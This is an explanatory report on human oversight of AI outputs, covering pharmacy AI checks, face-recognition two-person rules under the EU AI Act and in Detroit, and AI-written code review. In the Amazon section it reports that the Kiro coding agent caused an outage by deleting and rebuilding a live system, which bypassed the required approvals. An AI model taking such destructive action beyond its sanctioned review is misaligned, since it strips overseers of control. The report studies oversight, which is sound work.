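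None of these experiments used a current AI model. The flight aid, the plant's control system and the robot's marks all followed scripts in which the researchers chose where failures would occur. Participants could see the right answer once they looked in the right place. Someone reviewing an AI model's written recommendation often has to judge whether it is right without a gauge to consult, and the cases the model gets wrong may also be the ones people find difficult. Two careful, independent reviewers could then miss the same error, however well their employer dealt with social loafing.

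## Pharmacists checking the output of AI systems

Some pharmacists already check the output of AI systems at work, and others have done so in experiments. Unlike most participants in the automation experiments, these pharmacists have years of practice at recognising a wrong pill or an odd dose.

### Drafting directions at Amazon Pharmacy

When a doctor sends a direction such as "1 tab po qd", the pharmacy has to turn it into something a patient can follow, such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily". At Amazon's online pharmacy, a technician types the direction and a pharmacist verifies it. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system Amazon built to draft these directions.

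MEDIC first uses fixed rules to expand abbreviations and correct typing errors in the doctor's text. A small language model then picks out the dose, route, frequency and other parts. MEDIC compares these parts with a database of medicines and assembles them into a sentence. If the parts conflict with the database or the frequency is missing, MEDIC produces no draft, which happens for about one prescription in five.

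The technician can accept the draft, change it or type a new direction. MEDIC compares the technician's text with the doctor's and flags any difference in meaning. The pharmacist then verifies the finished direction and sends it back if it is wrong. Each direction sent back counts as a near miss. Two people therefore have a chance to catch a faulty draft.

Near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%) when MEDIC replaced the pharmacy's earlier software. Amazon, which developed MEDIC, reported this result but keeps the underlying error rates confidential. The result comes from comparing the periods before and after the change, so other changes at the pharmacy could have contributed.

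A bigger problem is that near misses include only the errors that pharmacists caught. The number of near misses falls if fewer errors reach pharmacists, but also if pharmacists miss more of them. Suppose that 100 faulty directions used to reach pharmacists, who caught 90 (invented figures). The table shows what a 33% fall in near misses could mean.

| | Errors reaching the pharmacist | Near misses | Errors reaching patients |
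|---|---|---|---|
| Before MEDIC | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| After, if pharmacists still catch 90% | 67 | 60 | 7 |
| After, if pharmacists catch 86% | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| After, if pharmacists catch 70% | 86 | 60 | 26 |

In this example, a drop in detection from 90% to 86% would cancel the benefit to patients. Pharmacists might well become a little less vigilant if they found fewer errors, as people did in the experiments with reliable machines. Pais and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct feedback from patients, which might have revealed errors that pharmacists missed.

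Pais and colleagues also tested MEDIC on 795 past errors in directions, and it flagged 95.1% of them. Pharmacists had caught all 795 at the time, so the test did not measure whether MEDIC finds errors that pharmacists miss. The researchers also report that the flags performed differently in live use.

The flags are not independent of the drafts, because MEDIC interprets the doctor's text in the same way for both. Suppose a doctor prescribes methotrexate once a week and MEDIC interprets this as once a day, a mistake that can kill. The technician accepts the draft with "once daily" in it. When MEDIC checks the technician's text, it interprets the doctor's direction again, makes the same mistake and finds no difference. Unless the database contains the right frequency, only the pharmacist can stop the error.

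Such misreadings seemed very rare in the researchers' test of the language model, which misclassified only six of 160,484 items. However, they had generated the test directions by the same method as most of the training directions, and real doctors' directions may contain wording that neither set included.

During the trial, Amazon also set up a queue for improving MEDIC. Specialists reviewed drafts that technicians had rejected or heavily edited, along with drafts that had led to a near miss, and used what they learned to retrain the model. Faulty drafts that the technician accepted and the pharmacist passed would never enter this queue, so they could not inform the retraining.

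The study also compared MEDIC with other language models on 1,200 past prescriptions. Compared with MEDIC, a model trained on 1.5 million of Amazon's directions made 1.5 times as many errors that could have become near misses. Most of MEDIC's advantage came from not drafting the difficult cases. On the prescriptions that MEDIC drafted, the other model made 42% fewer errors. The best version of Claude 2.1, a general-purpose model from 2023, made 4.4 times as many errors as MEDIC overall, but this is weak evidence about current models.

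### An AI system that recognises pills

University of Michigan researchers held focus groups with eight pharmacists to help design an AI system for the final check of the filled bottle (Zheng, Rowell and colleagues, 2023, *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors*). The pharmacists described pills that look alike, constant interruptions and long shifts. Barcode scanning only partly helps, because the barcode identifies the package and not the pills in the patient's bottle.

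The pharmacists generally wanted the AI to help with the check, with a pharmacist stepping in depending on the drug's risk and the AI's confidence. They also wanted an "unsure" option besides accept and reject. These are the preferences of eight people, and they do not show which arrangement catches the most errors.

The system predicts from a photograph which product is in the bottle. It makes 50 predictions for each photograph, with random parts of its network switched off each time, and the spread of the predictions indicates how uncertain it is. The screen shows a tick or a cross for the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line. It can also show a chart of the 50 predictions.

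Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, tested the system with 30 pharmacists. Each compared 200 photographs of filled bottles with reference pictures, 100 with AI help and 100 without. Half saw only ticks and crosses, and the others also saw the chart.

The system normally identifies about 98.5% of photographs correctly, but the researchers chose photographs that would produce many more mistakes. Its advice was wrong for 18 of the 100 bottles. For three others it misidentified the pills but still gave the right advice, so the paper reports its accuracy as 79%.

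| AI's advice | Number of bottles | Correct decisions without AI | With ticks and crosses | With ticks, crosses and chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject (pills were wrong) | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Accept (pills were right) | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Reject (pills were right) | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Accept (pills were wrong) | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

Overall, pharmacists made the right decision for 91.3% of bottles without AI, 94.2% with ticks and crosses, and 93.1% when they also had the chart. The comparison is not exact because the figures without AI come from a separate set of bottles.

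Lester and colleagues conclude that the chart protected pharmacists from bad advice to accept the wrong pills. The evidence for this is very thin, because the two percentages in the last row represent 23 and 25 correct decisions out of 30, and every pharmacist saw the same two bottles. The trial can't show whether the AI made pharmacists more likely to accept wrong pills than they would have been without it.

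### Overruling a correct warning

The trial provides better evidence about how pharmacists respond to warnings. In the AI block, each pharmacist saw 24 bottles with the wrong pills. With ticks and crosses, they accepted about 2.3 of these on average, including about 1.8 that the AI had correctly rejected. With the chart, they accepted about 1.2, including 0.9 that the AI had rejected. Without AI, the equivalent number accepted was 4.5.

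The AI helped, but pharmacists lost some of the benefit by overruling it when it was right. If a rejection by either the AI or the pharmacist had held the bottle for another check, fewer than 0.5 of the 24 would have got through.

Pharmacists had some reason to overrule the AI, since 16 of its 38 rejections were false alarms. A more accurate AI would not necessarily solve this, because wrong pills are rare. When the system misidentifies the pills in a correct bottle, it advises the pharmacist to reject them because they appear not to match the prescription. At 98.5% accuracy, this would happen with about 15 per 1,000 correct bottles. If only five bottles per 1,000 contained the wrong pills (an invented figure), about three-quarters of the AI's rejections would be false. Pharmacists might come to dismiss these warnings as they do drug interaction alerts.

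A rule requiring a second person to look at each rejected bottle before its release would prevent a pharmacist from dismissing a warning alone. In this example, someone would have to recheck about 20 bottles to find five with the wrong pills.

### Did the AI save time?

Pharmacists who saw only ticks and crosses from the AI were no faster than when they worked without it. Those who also saw a chart were faster than without AI, except when the AI wrongly rejected the right pills. Even then, they took 7.6 seconds on average, compared with 9.3 seconds for the group without the chart.

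The chart may not be the reason for the difference in speed, because the groups were small and differed in age and experience. The pharmacists who saw the chart were 36 years old on average, and the others were 43. Only one of the 15 in the chart group had worked for more than 20 years, compared with five in the other group.

Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, used webcams to track the same pharmacists' eyes. Those with the chart looked at the photograph of the filled bottle for longer (a median of 0.92 seconds, versus 0.80 for the others). This seems to conflict with their faster decisions, but decision time also includes time spent looking elsewhere, and the researchers excluded some eye-tracking data as unreliable.

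In about 42% of the checks with AI help, the pharmacist looked at the ticks and crosses before either picture, and so knew the AI's answer before beginning to form their own, as in a primed double check. Tsai and colleagues found that pharmacists looked longer at the filled bottle when the AI's advice was wrong (1.30 seconds, compared with 0.81). Most of the wrong advice was false alarms, so this does not show that they looked more carefully when the AI accepted the wrong pills.

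Pharmacists probably relied on the AI less in this trial than they would at work, because almost a quarter of the bottles held the wrong pills and, after each AI-assisted check, the screen showed the pharmacists whether they had been right.

The chart could also make some mistakes more persuasive. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, which reports other results from the trial, one pharmacist said that red and yellow on the chart made them slow down, and another said that an all-green chart made the decision easier. These reactions are helpful if the AI is uncertain when it makes mistakes, but a green chart next to the wrong pills would encourage the pharmacist to accept them.

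### A nasal spray in Shanghai

In Michigan, a pharmacist looked at every bottle. When software instead decides which prescriptions a pharmacist sees, the pharmacist may never see errors that the software does not recognise. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The hospital's review system uses fixed rules, not machine learning, to check each prescription when the doctor issues it.

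In 2024 the system flagged 123,914 of about 2.6 million prescriptions. Some flags were reminders that doctors could ignore. Others required the doctor to change the prescription or give a reason for keeping it. If a pharmacist was online, the prescription and the reason went to the pharmacist, who had 30 seconds to respond before the system issued the prescription. Pharmacists reviewed only 1,384 of the flagged prescriptions (1.1%), and the time ran out on 295 of those.

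The system missed almost all of one common dosing error. The recommended dose of mometasone, a steroid nasal spray, is one spray in each nostril for children aged 3 to 11 and two in each nostril for adults. The hospital's ordering software filled in the dose as 2, meaning two sprays per nostril, but the review system treated the 2 as the total for both nostrils, which would be the recommended dose for a child.

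If a doctor prescribed the spray for a six-year-old and left the 2 unchanged, the prescription was for four sprays, twice the recommended dose. The review system calculated the dose as two sprays, which is right for a child, and raised no alert.

From January to March 2024, the system flagged two to four wrong doses of the spray each month. Pharmacists then found that the two systems were reading the field differently and changed the rule on 15 April. In May, the system flagged 3,022 wrong doses, about 1,000 times as many. From May to December, it flagged about 2,000 a month. If doctors had prescribed the spray in the same way earlier in the year, about 6,000 wrong doses may have got through between January and March.

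Checking the prescriptions again with the same rule would not have helped, because a second copy of the system would also have read 2 as the total. In the terms used for human checkers, the two checks would have been completely dependent. A person who made the same assumption about the field would also have passed the dose.

An AI system trained on the hospital's past prescriptions might have had the same problem, because it would have learned from prescriptions for thousands of children that a 2 in the dose field was normal. The language model that Amazon trained on 1.5 million directions could likewise have learned any mistakes that Amazon's pharmacists regularly approved.

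Tang and colleagues conclude that the system can't replace pharmacists' judgement. The example supports this, but the pharmacists found the error by comparing how two computer systems handled a field. Reviewing more of the flagged prescriptions would not have revealed it, because the system rarely flagged these doses. Tang and colleagues also could not count errors in prescriptions the system did not flag, so it may miss other types of error too.

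### Does an AI count as a second checker?

An independent double check requires the second checker to work from the original source without knowing the first checker's answer. An AI system can meet this requirement and still miss the same errors as the pharmacist.

The Michigan system looks at the pills themselves, but it compares them with the product listed on the prescription record. If the technician had entered the wrong drug, the pills would match the record, and both the AI and a pharmacist who looked only at the same screen would miss the error. To catch it, one of them would need to check the doctor's order.

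The two checkers should also tend to make different mistakes. AI systems do not get tired or distracted by phone calls, so they should be less likely than a colleague to miss an error because the pharmacy is busy. But AI systems and pharmacists may find the same items difficult. In a later Michigan study by Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, 93% of the AI's mistakes were confusions between pills of the same colour and shape. Pharmacists in the focus groups had also said that similar-looking pills were a problem. For such pills, reading the imprint under magnification might add more than a second opinion based on the same photograph.

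Kim and colleagues had 50 pharmacists use two versions of the system. In one, they saw the AI's verdict from the start. In the other, they decided first and saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed. When the AI wrongly challenged a correct decision, the pharmacists' trust in it fell by about 18 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 16 points when they saw the same kind of false alarm from the start.

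That difference is small, and the paper reports trust rather than accuracy. Studies of accuracy have had mixed results. According to Kim and colleagues, Yin and others found that physicians made more accurate diagnoses when they saw the AI's advice after making their own first judgement. Fogliato and others found the opposite with veterinary radiologists, who rarely changed their minds after seeing the AI's answer. Hiding the AI's answer at first probably helps only if people are willing to reconsider when they see it.

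As with the circuit boards, it also leaves the whole check to the pharmacist, and the Berlin experiments suggest it would not prevent social loafing.

Recording both verdicts separately also lets a pharmacy estimate how many errors both checkers missed. Suppose that over a year the pharmacist and the AI both reject 80 wrong bottles, the AI alone rejects 16, and the pharmacist alone rejects 5. The pharmacist caught 80 of the 96 that the AI caught, or 83%. If the pharmacist caught 83% of all wrong bottles, and that was 85 bottles, there were about 102 in total. The two checkers found 101 between them, so they missed about one.

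This estimate assumes that the pharmacist and the AI miss errors independently. If both tend to miss errors on the same pills, the real number is higher, and the records won't show it. To find out, a pharmacy would have to check a random sample of the bottles that both accepted against the original orders.

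## Two-person review rules for AI outputs

In some fields, laws or employers already set how many people must approve an AI system's output. The European Union and the Detroit police each have a two-person rule for face recognition. Software companies are still deciding how many engineers should review AI-written code.

### The European rule for face matches

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for *high-risk* AI systems, a legal category that includes systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject its output and stop it. Paragraph 5 adds a second person for only one type of system, *remote biometric identification*, which recognises people from a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. An example is a system that compares faces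 at a football ground's gates with pictures of banned supporters.

According to the European Commission's online edition of the current *Article 14*, the organisation using the system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The supplier must build in a safeguard to ensure this or specify one for the organisation to put in place. For example, the software could withhold a match from staff until two different accounts had confirmed it.

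The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. Police forces are not automatically exempt, but the organisations most likely to arrest or deport someone because of a match can be. As a result, a suspect facing arrest could have weaker protection than a supporter entering a stadium.

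Nobody has to comply yet. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, amended the Act. Under the amended *Article 113*, the requirements for this group of systems apply from 2 December 2027. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, gives the same date. It also lists an August 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities, which comes from a transitional rule for systems already on the market.

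The Commission has not yet explained how the two people should work. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk. FPF lists upcoming guidance on risk management, quality management and monitoring after sale, but none specifically on Article 14.

### Can the second person see the first one's answer?

The Act does not define "separately". A strict reading would require each person to reach a verdict without knowing the other's, as in an independent double check. A loose reading would require only that two people each verify the output, even if the second knows the first's verdict.

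Recital 73 explains the purpose of the rule but is not binding by itself. According to *Recital 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the two people may come from the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system. The rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it could be enough for the system's logs to record the "separate verifications" automatically. The limit on burden fits the loose reading better, because hiding one person's verdict from the other would normally take extra work. The plural "verifications" suggests that each person must check the match. A supervisor who approves the operator's decision without looking at the faces has not verified anything, so that arrangement probably breaks the rule on either reading.

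A reasonable argument also supports the strict reading. Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a second person who mostly repeats the first one's verdict does little to reduce those risks. No court will have to choose between the readings before the rule applies.

Under either reading, both reviewers would start with the name or picture that the AI system has proposed, because people can't confirm an identification unless they know what it is.

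Article 14 sets no maximum number of cases per person and no minimum time per case, unlike the American rules on cervical smears. Its general requirement that oversight be commensurate with the risk might allow a regulator to object to an absurd workload. Article 14 also has no rule on records, but Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each result. The logs do not have to show what either person looked at, or whether one saw the other's verdict.

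### One match, confirmed twice

Suppose the football ground's system compares a man at the gate with 2,000 banned supporters and picks out the face most like his, with a similarity score of 91%. The operator looks at the two pictures side by side for six seconds and clicks "confirm". The supervisor then sees the same pictures and score, with a note that the operator has confirmed the match, and clicks "confirm" after four seconds. Both have completed the training and have the authority to reject a match, and the log records their names and the times they clicked.

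The stewards turn the man away, but he only looks like the banned supporter. On the loose reading, everyone has complied with Article 14(5).

The supervisor was in much the same position as the nurse whose colleague tells her the syringe contains 340 mg. Removing the operator's verdict from her screen would make her check less dependent on his, but both would still see the same score and the same slightly blurred picture. The system also searches for the most similar face, so its mistakes tend to be lookalikes, the cases in which two careful people are most likely to make the same mistake.

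If each reviewer alone would accept 10% of wrong matches, both would accept 1% to 10% of them under the nuclear engineers' formulas, depending on how much the operator's decision influences the supervisor's. The log would show two valid confirmations for every wrongly accepted match, whether or not the supervisor judged it independently.

Asking the man for identification might help more than a second look at the pictures because it would give the steward new information, like a nurse who weighs the child again instead of trusting the chart. Article 14(5) does not require either reviewer to seek new information.

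### Testing whether the oversight works

A regulator could check the football ground's compliance by reading its procedures or by measuring how well its staff catch mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares these approaches for Article 14 as a whole.

An auditor with a checklist would ask whether staff have been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. For the two-person rule, the obvious question is whether two authorised people confirm each match, and the football ground would pass. Checklists take little effort, but Langer and colleagues warn that an organisation can satisfy one and still have ineffective oversight. They also point out that items could be added endlessly, such as limits on how long one person may do the work.

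The alternative is an experiment in which staff monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice and override its mistakes. Langer and colleagues do not discuss planting false matches, but doing so would be a natural way to test the review at the football ground. If 200 lookalikes were planted and each reviewer accepted 10% when working alone, a pair with independent misses would accept about 2 and a highly dependent pair about 11, a difference an auditor could detect fairly easily. Running the test with and without the operator's verdict on the supervisor's screen would show whether hiding it helps.

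Tests like this need people who know how to run experiments. The results from one football ground may not apply to an airport, and an organisation might have to repeat the test whenever the software or staff changed. Langer and colleagues suggest using experiments where a checklist leaves doubt. This would keep costs down, but an auditor who doesn't know about priming may not doubt a primed review, because the two confirmations look complete.

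Standards bodies are still working out what organisations must show. Langer and colleagues note that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its choice afterwards as the best one possible.

### Detroit's second examiners

The Detroit police have used a similar rule for several years. Robert Williams and Michael Oliver were arrested after face recognition misidentified them in 2019. The city's police board approved its first face recognition policy that year. According to the local news site BridgeDetroit, police analysts had to verify any match and a supervisor had to approve the verification. The policy allowed searches only for suspected violent crimes and home invasions, and a match could never be the sole basis for an arrest.

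Knowt's *FACIAL REGONITION*, an unofficial copy of the department's directive on a study website, contains a stricter version. The examiner who finds a possible match must corroborate it with at least one other examiner and a supervisor. All of them sign, and a report explains how the examiner reached the conclusion. "Corroborate" suggests that the second examiner knows the first one's answer, but the directive does not seem to make this clear.

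In slides published by the American Civil Liberties Union, the Detroit Police Department (2024) said that a policy requiring an analyst and a supervisor to approve matches would have prevented the Williams case. This is plausible, but a match still led to a wrongful arrest in 2023, when the policy had been in force for more than three years. Police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, on suspicion of robbery and carjacking, and held her for 11 hours. If the unit followed the policy, both an analyst and a supervisor had approved the match.

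Detroit's police chief, James White, said that the detective "should have done a better job", according to BridgeDetroit. ACLU of Minnesota quotes him as saying that going straight from a match to a photo lineup can "taint" the lineup, because the police may be presenting the person who looks most like the suspect. An eyewitness who picks out that person seems to confirm the match, but the software chose the picture because of the resemblance. The examiners, the supervisor and the witness can all be right that the two faces look alike even if the woman is innocent.

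White's new rules addressed this weakness. Officers had to show witnesses one photograph at a time instead of six together, and supervisors had to find an independent basis for suspecting the person. The second rule required evidence that another look at the photographs can't provide, such as whether the person was near the scene.

The numbers of searches and known wrongful arrests are too small to show whether the second examiner helps. Biometric Update reports 136 searches in 2021 and 100 in 2023, including the one that led to Woodruff's arrest. A report in the AI Incident Database lists three known wrongful arrests in Detroit, out of seven in the United States at the time. People may not learn that face recognition played a part in their arrest, so the true number could be higher. The department also made fewer searches in 2024, after it tightened its rules, and fewer searches could lead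 to fewer wrongful arrests even if the reviewers were no better at spotting bad matches. Useful evidence would include how many of the software's proposed matches the examiners rejected, and how many of those they accepted turned out to be wrong.

### Code review after a company doubled its output

Programmers normally ask a colleague to review a change before it becomes part of the main program. The proposed change is called a *pull request*, and adding it to the program is called *merging*. This review is already a two-person check, with the author as the first person. If an AI tool wrote the code and the author only skimmed it, the reviewer may be the first person to read it carefully.

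He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that in June 2025 set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

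| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with a human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

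For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handled 310. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues report that the load per reviewer doubled. That figure matches total pull requests divided by the number of reviewers (3.1 ÷ 1.5), so it seems to include changes no human reviewed. Each reviewer handled about 1.6 times as many changes if only those with a human review are counted. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

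Most of the extra work was approving pull requests without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. A silent approval counts as a documented check, but the record doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code.

He et al. compared code changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-authored were no less likely to have a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. The fall in human review seems to have come from the volume of work and the company's decision to rely on automated review, rather than from special trust in AI-written changes.

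### What a flat revert rate can show

The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier merged change) fell slightly, and the share that were merged stayed about the same. Reverts should have become more common if weaker review had let many more faults through.

Human review may not have been preventing many of the faults that lead to reverts, or the AI reviewers may have caught what humans used to catch. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because the company increased its use of AI review while its human review was declining.

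A third possibility is that faults increased without raising the revert rate. An engineer has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it, much as hospital staff have to notice an error before reporting it. The engineer may also repair the code instead of reverting it, and AI tools probably make repair easier. Some faults cause trouble only after months, and some make the program harder to change without ever breaking it.

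A revert rate can also barely change when one kind of fault becomes much more common. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of pull requests are reverts and a tenth of those undo faults that a reviewer could have caught. If reviewers began to miss twice as many of these faults, the rate would rise only from 2.0% to 2.2%.

According to the researchers' model, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown to 2.6 times their earlier level by April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes could be repairs to new AI-written code, or to old faults that developers finally had time to deal with. He and colleagues checked whether developers opened a fix in the same part of the company's code within seven days of their own change. They did so about 5 percentage points more often after an AI-authored change, but they also opened a new feature about 5 points more often,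 so the AI users were busier in general, with no noticeable shift toward repairs. This is evidence against a large increase in obvious faults, though it misses fixes made by colleagues or after more than two weeks, the longest period the researchers tested.

He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly but that they can't rule out slower damage, which seems right. The company they studied had unlimited AI tools, many new projects and AI reviewers in place. The flat rate is decent evidence that reducing human review did not cause an immediate disaster there, but weak evidence that human review was unnecessary.

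Other evidence suggests that review is less common where people use AI heavily. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. A human other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may be due more to which contributors use AI than to how reviewers treat AI-assisted code. The rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", who run many AI agents at once. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before any AI-written pull requests appeared in the data, so part of the difference already existed by then.

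*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports interviews with 24 developers who had heavy review loads. They described fatigue and reviews that colleagues skipped or did superficially. Some used AI to decide which changes needed their attention. The paper also mentions StrongDM, a company whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of code.

### Amazon and the second approval

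In 2026, journalists reported that Amazon was moving the other way and requiring more human approval. The company disputes much of this.

The first incident was an outage in December 2025 that affected one Amazon cloud service in one region. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* summarises a Financial Times report that an AI coding agent called Kiro caused the 13-hour outage by choosing to delete and rebuild the system it was working on. Kiro's changes normally needed approval from two people, but the agent had the same permissions as the engineer operating it, and those were broader than they should have been. Amazon blames the engineer's permissions, not the AI, and says any tool could have caused the same problem.

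Both accounts suggest that the approval rule failed because the agent could act without the two reviewers, not because the reviewers missed an error. A two-person rule works only if the software enforces it, and an AI agent that inherits an engineer's permissions can also inherit the ability to bypass it.

Amazon's response included mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack noted that the company did not say who counts as a peer or whether the requirement covered access by AI agents. A peer who approves an agent's access may not see what the agent does with it.

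In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, Fortune (2026) reported that a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, planned to require more senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. It says that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal web page. Another Fortune (2026) article, citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before a meeting.

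NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 of Amazon's most important systems, with two reviews and written documentation required before any change went live. This may be compatible with Amazon's denial, because the rule would apply to every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer used AI.

These reports date from the time of the announcements, so they contain no evidence of whether extra approvals reduced outages. Even if outages fell over the 90 days, the approvals might not be the cause. Companies usually tighten their rules after an unusually bad period, and a calmer one often follows anyway. Amazon would also have fixed the specific faults behind the outages.

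If the second engineer had asked the same AI tool or read the same outdated web page, both engineers would probably have agreed on the wrong action. An engineer who had worked on the system for years might have known that the page was out of date. This is a reason to choose the second person for their knowledge of the system, and seniority is only a rough guide to that knowledge.

### Reasons other than catching errors

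Organisations also use two-person rules to stop one person from acting alone. Hospitals do this with controlled drugs, and software companies have a similar reason to require review. An engineer who wants to add a hidden way into a payment system must get a colleague to approve the change. Even if the colleague does not work out the correct code independently, the engineer has to disguise the change, persuade the colleague or find an accomplice, and each of these increases the chance of discovery.

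The protection is weaker if reviewers approve silently, because a well-disguised change may get through. It can disappear if software is allowed to give the only approval. At the company He and colleagues studied, about a third of pull requests got no human review, and some were approved automatically. A dishonest engineer would have had to deceive only the automated reviewer on those changes. A company worried about insiders should therefore require a second human reviewer with a separate account, and prevent any AI agent from using that person's permission to approve.

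Accountability is another reason to require two reviewers. If a stadium wrongly bars someone or the police wrongly arrest someone, a person should be able to explain the decision, and saying that the computer chose them is a poor explanation. With two named reviewers, there are two people to ask. But naming people does not necessarily make them more careful, as the experiment with professional pilots found, and each reviewer may feel that the other was responsible. The rule can still be worth having if it ensures that someone must answer for the decision.

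Review also spreads knowledge. A colleague who reads a change learns how that part of the program works and can repair it when the author is away. This could matter more with AI-written code, since the author may not know it well either. An engineer who approves without reading learns nothing, so this benefit, like error detection, depends on careful review.

Finally, a second approval leaves a record for later investigation, though its usefulness depends on what people write down. Two names and two times would show who let the wrong supporter's match through but not why. If the Detroit unit follows its directive and reports how the examiner reached a conclusion, a defence lawyer can question the reasoning and an auditor can compare it with the photographs. Recording each person's verdict before they see the other's would also help an auditor estimate how many wrong matches both missed.
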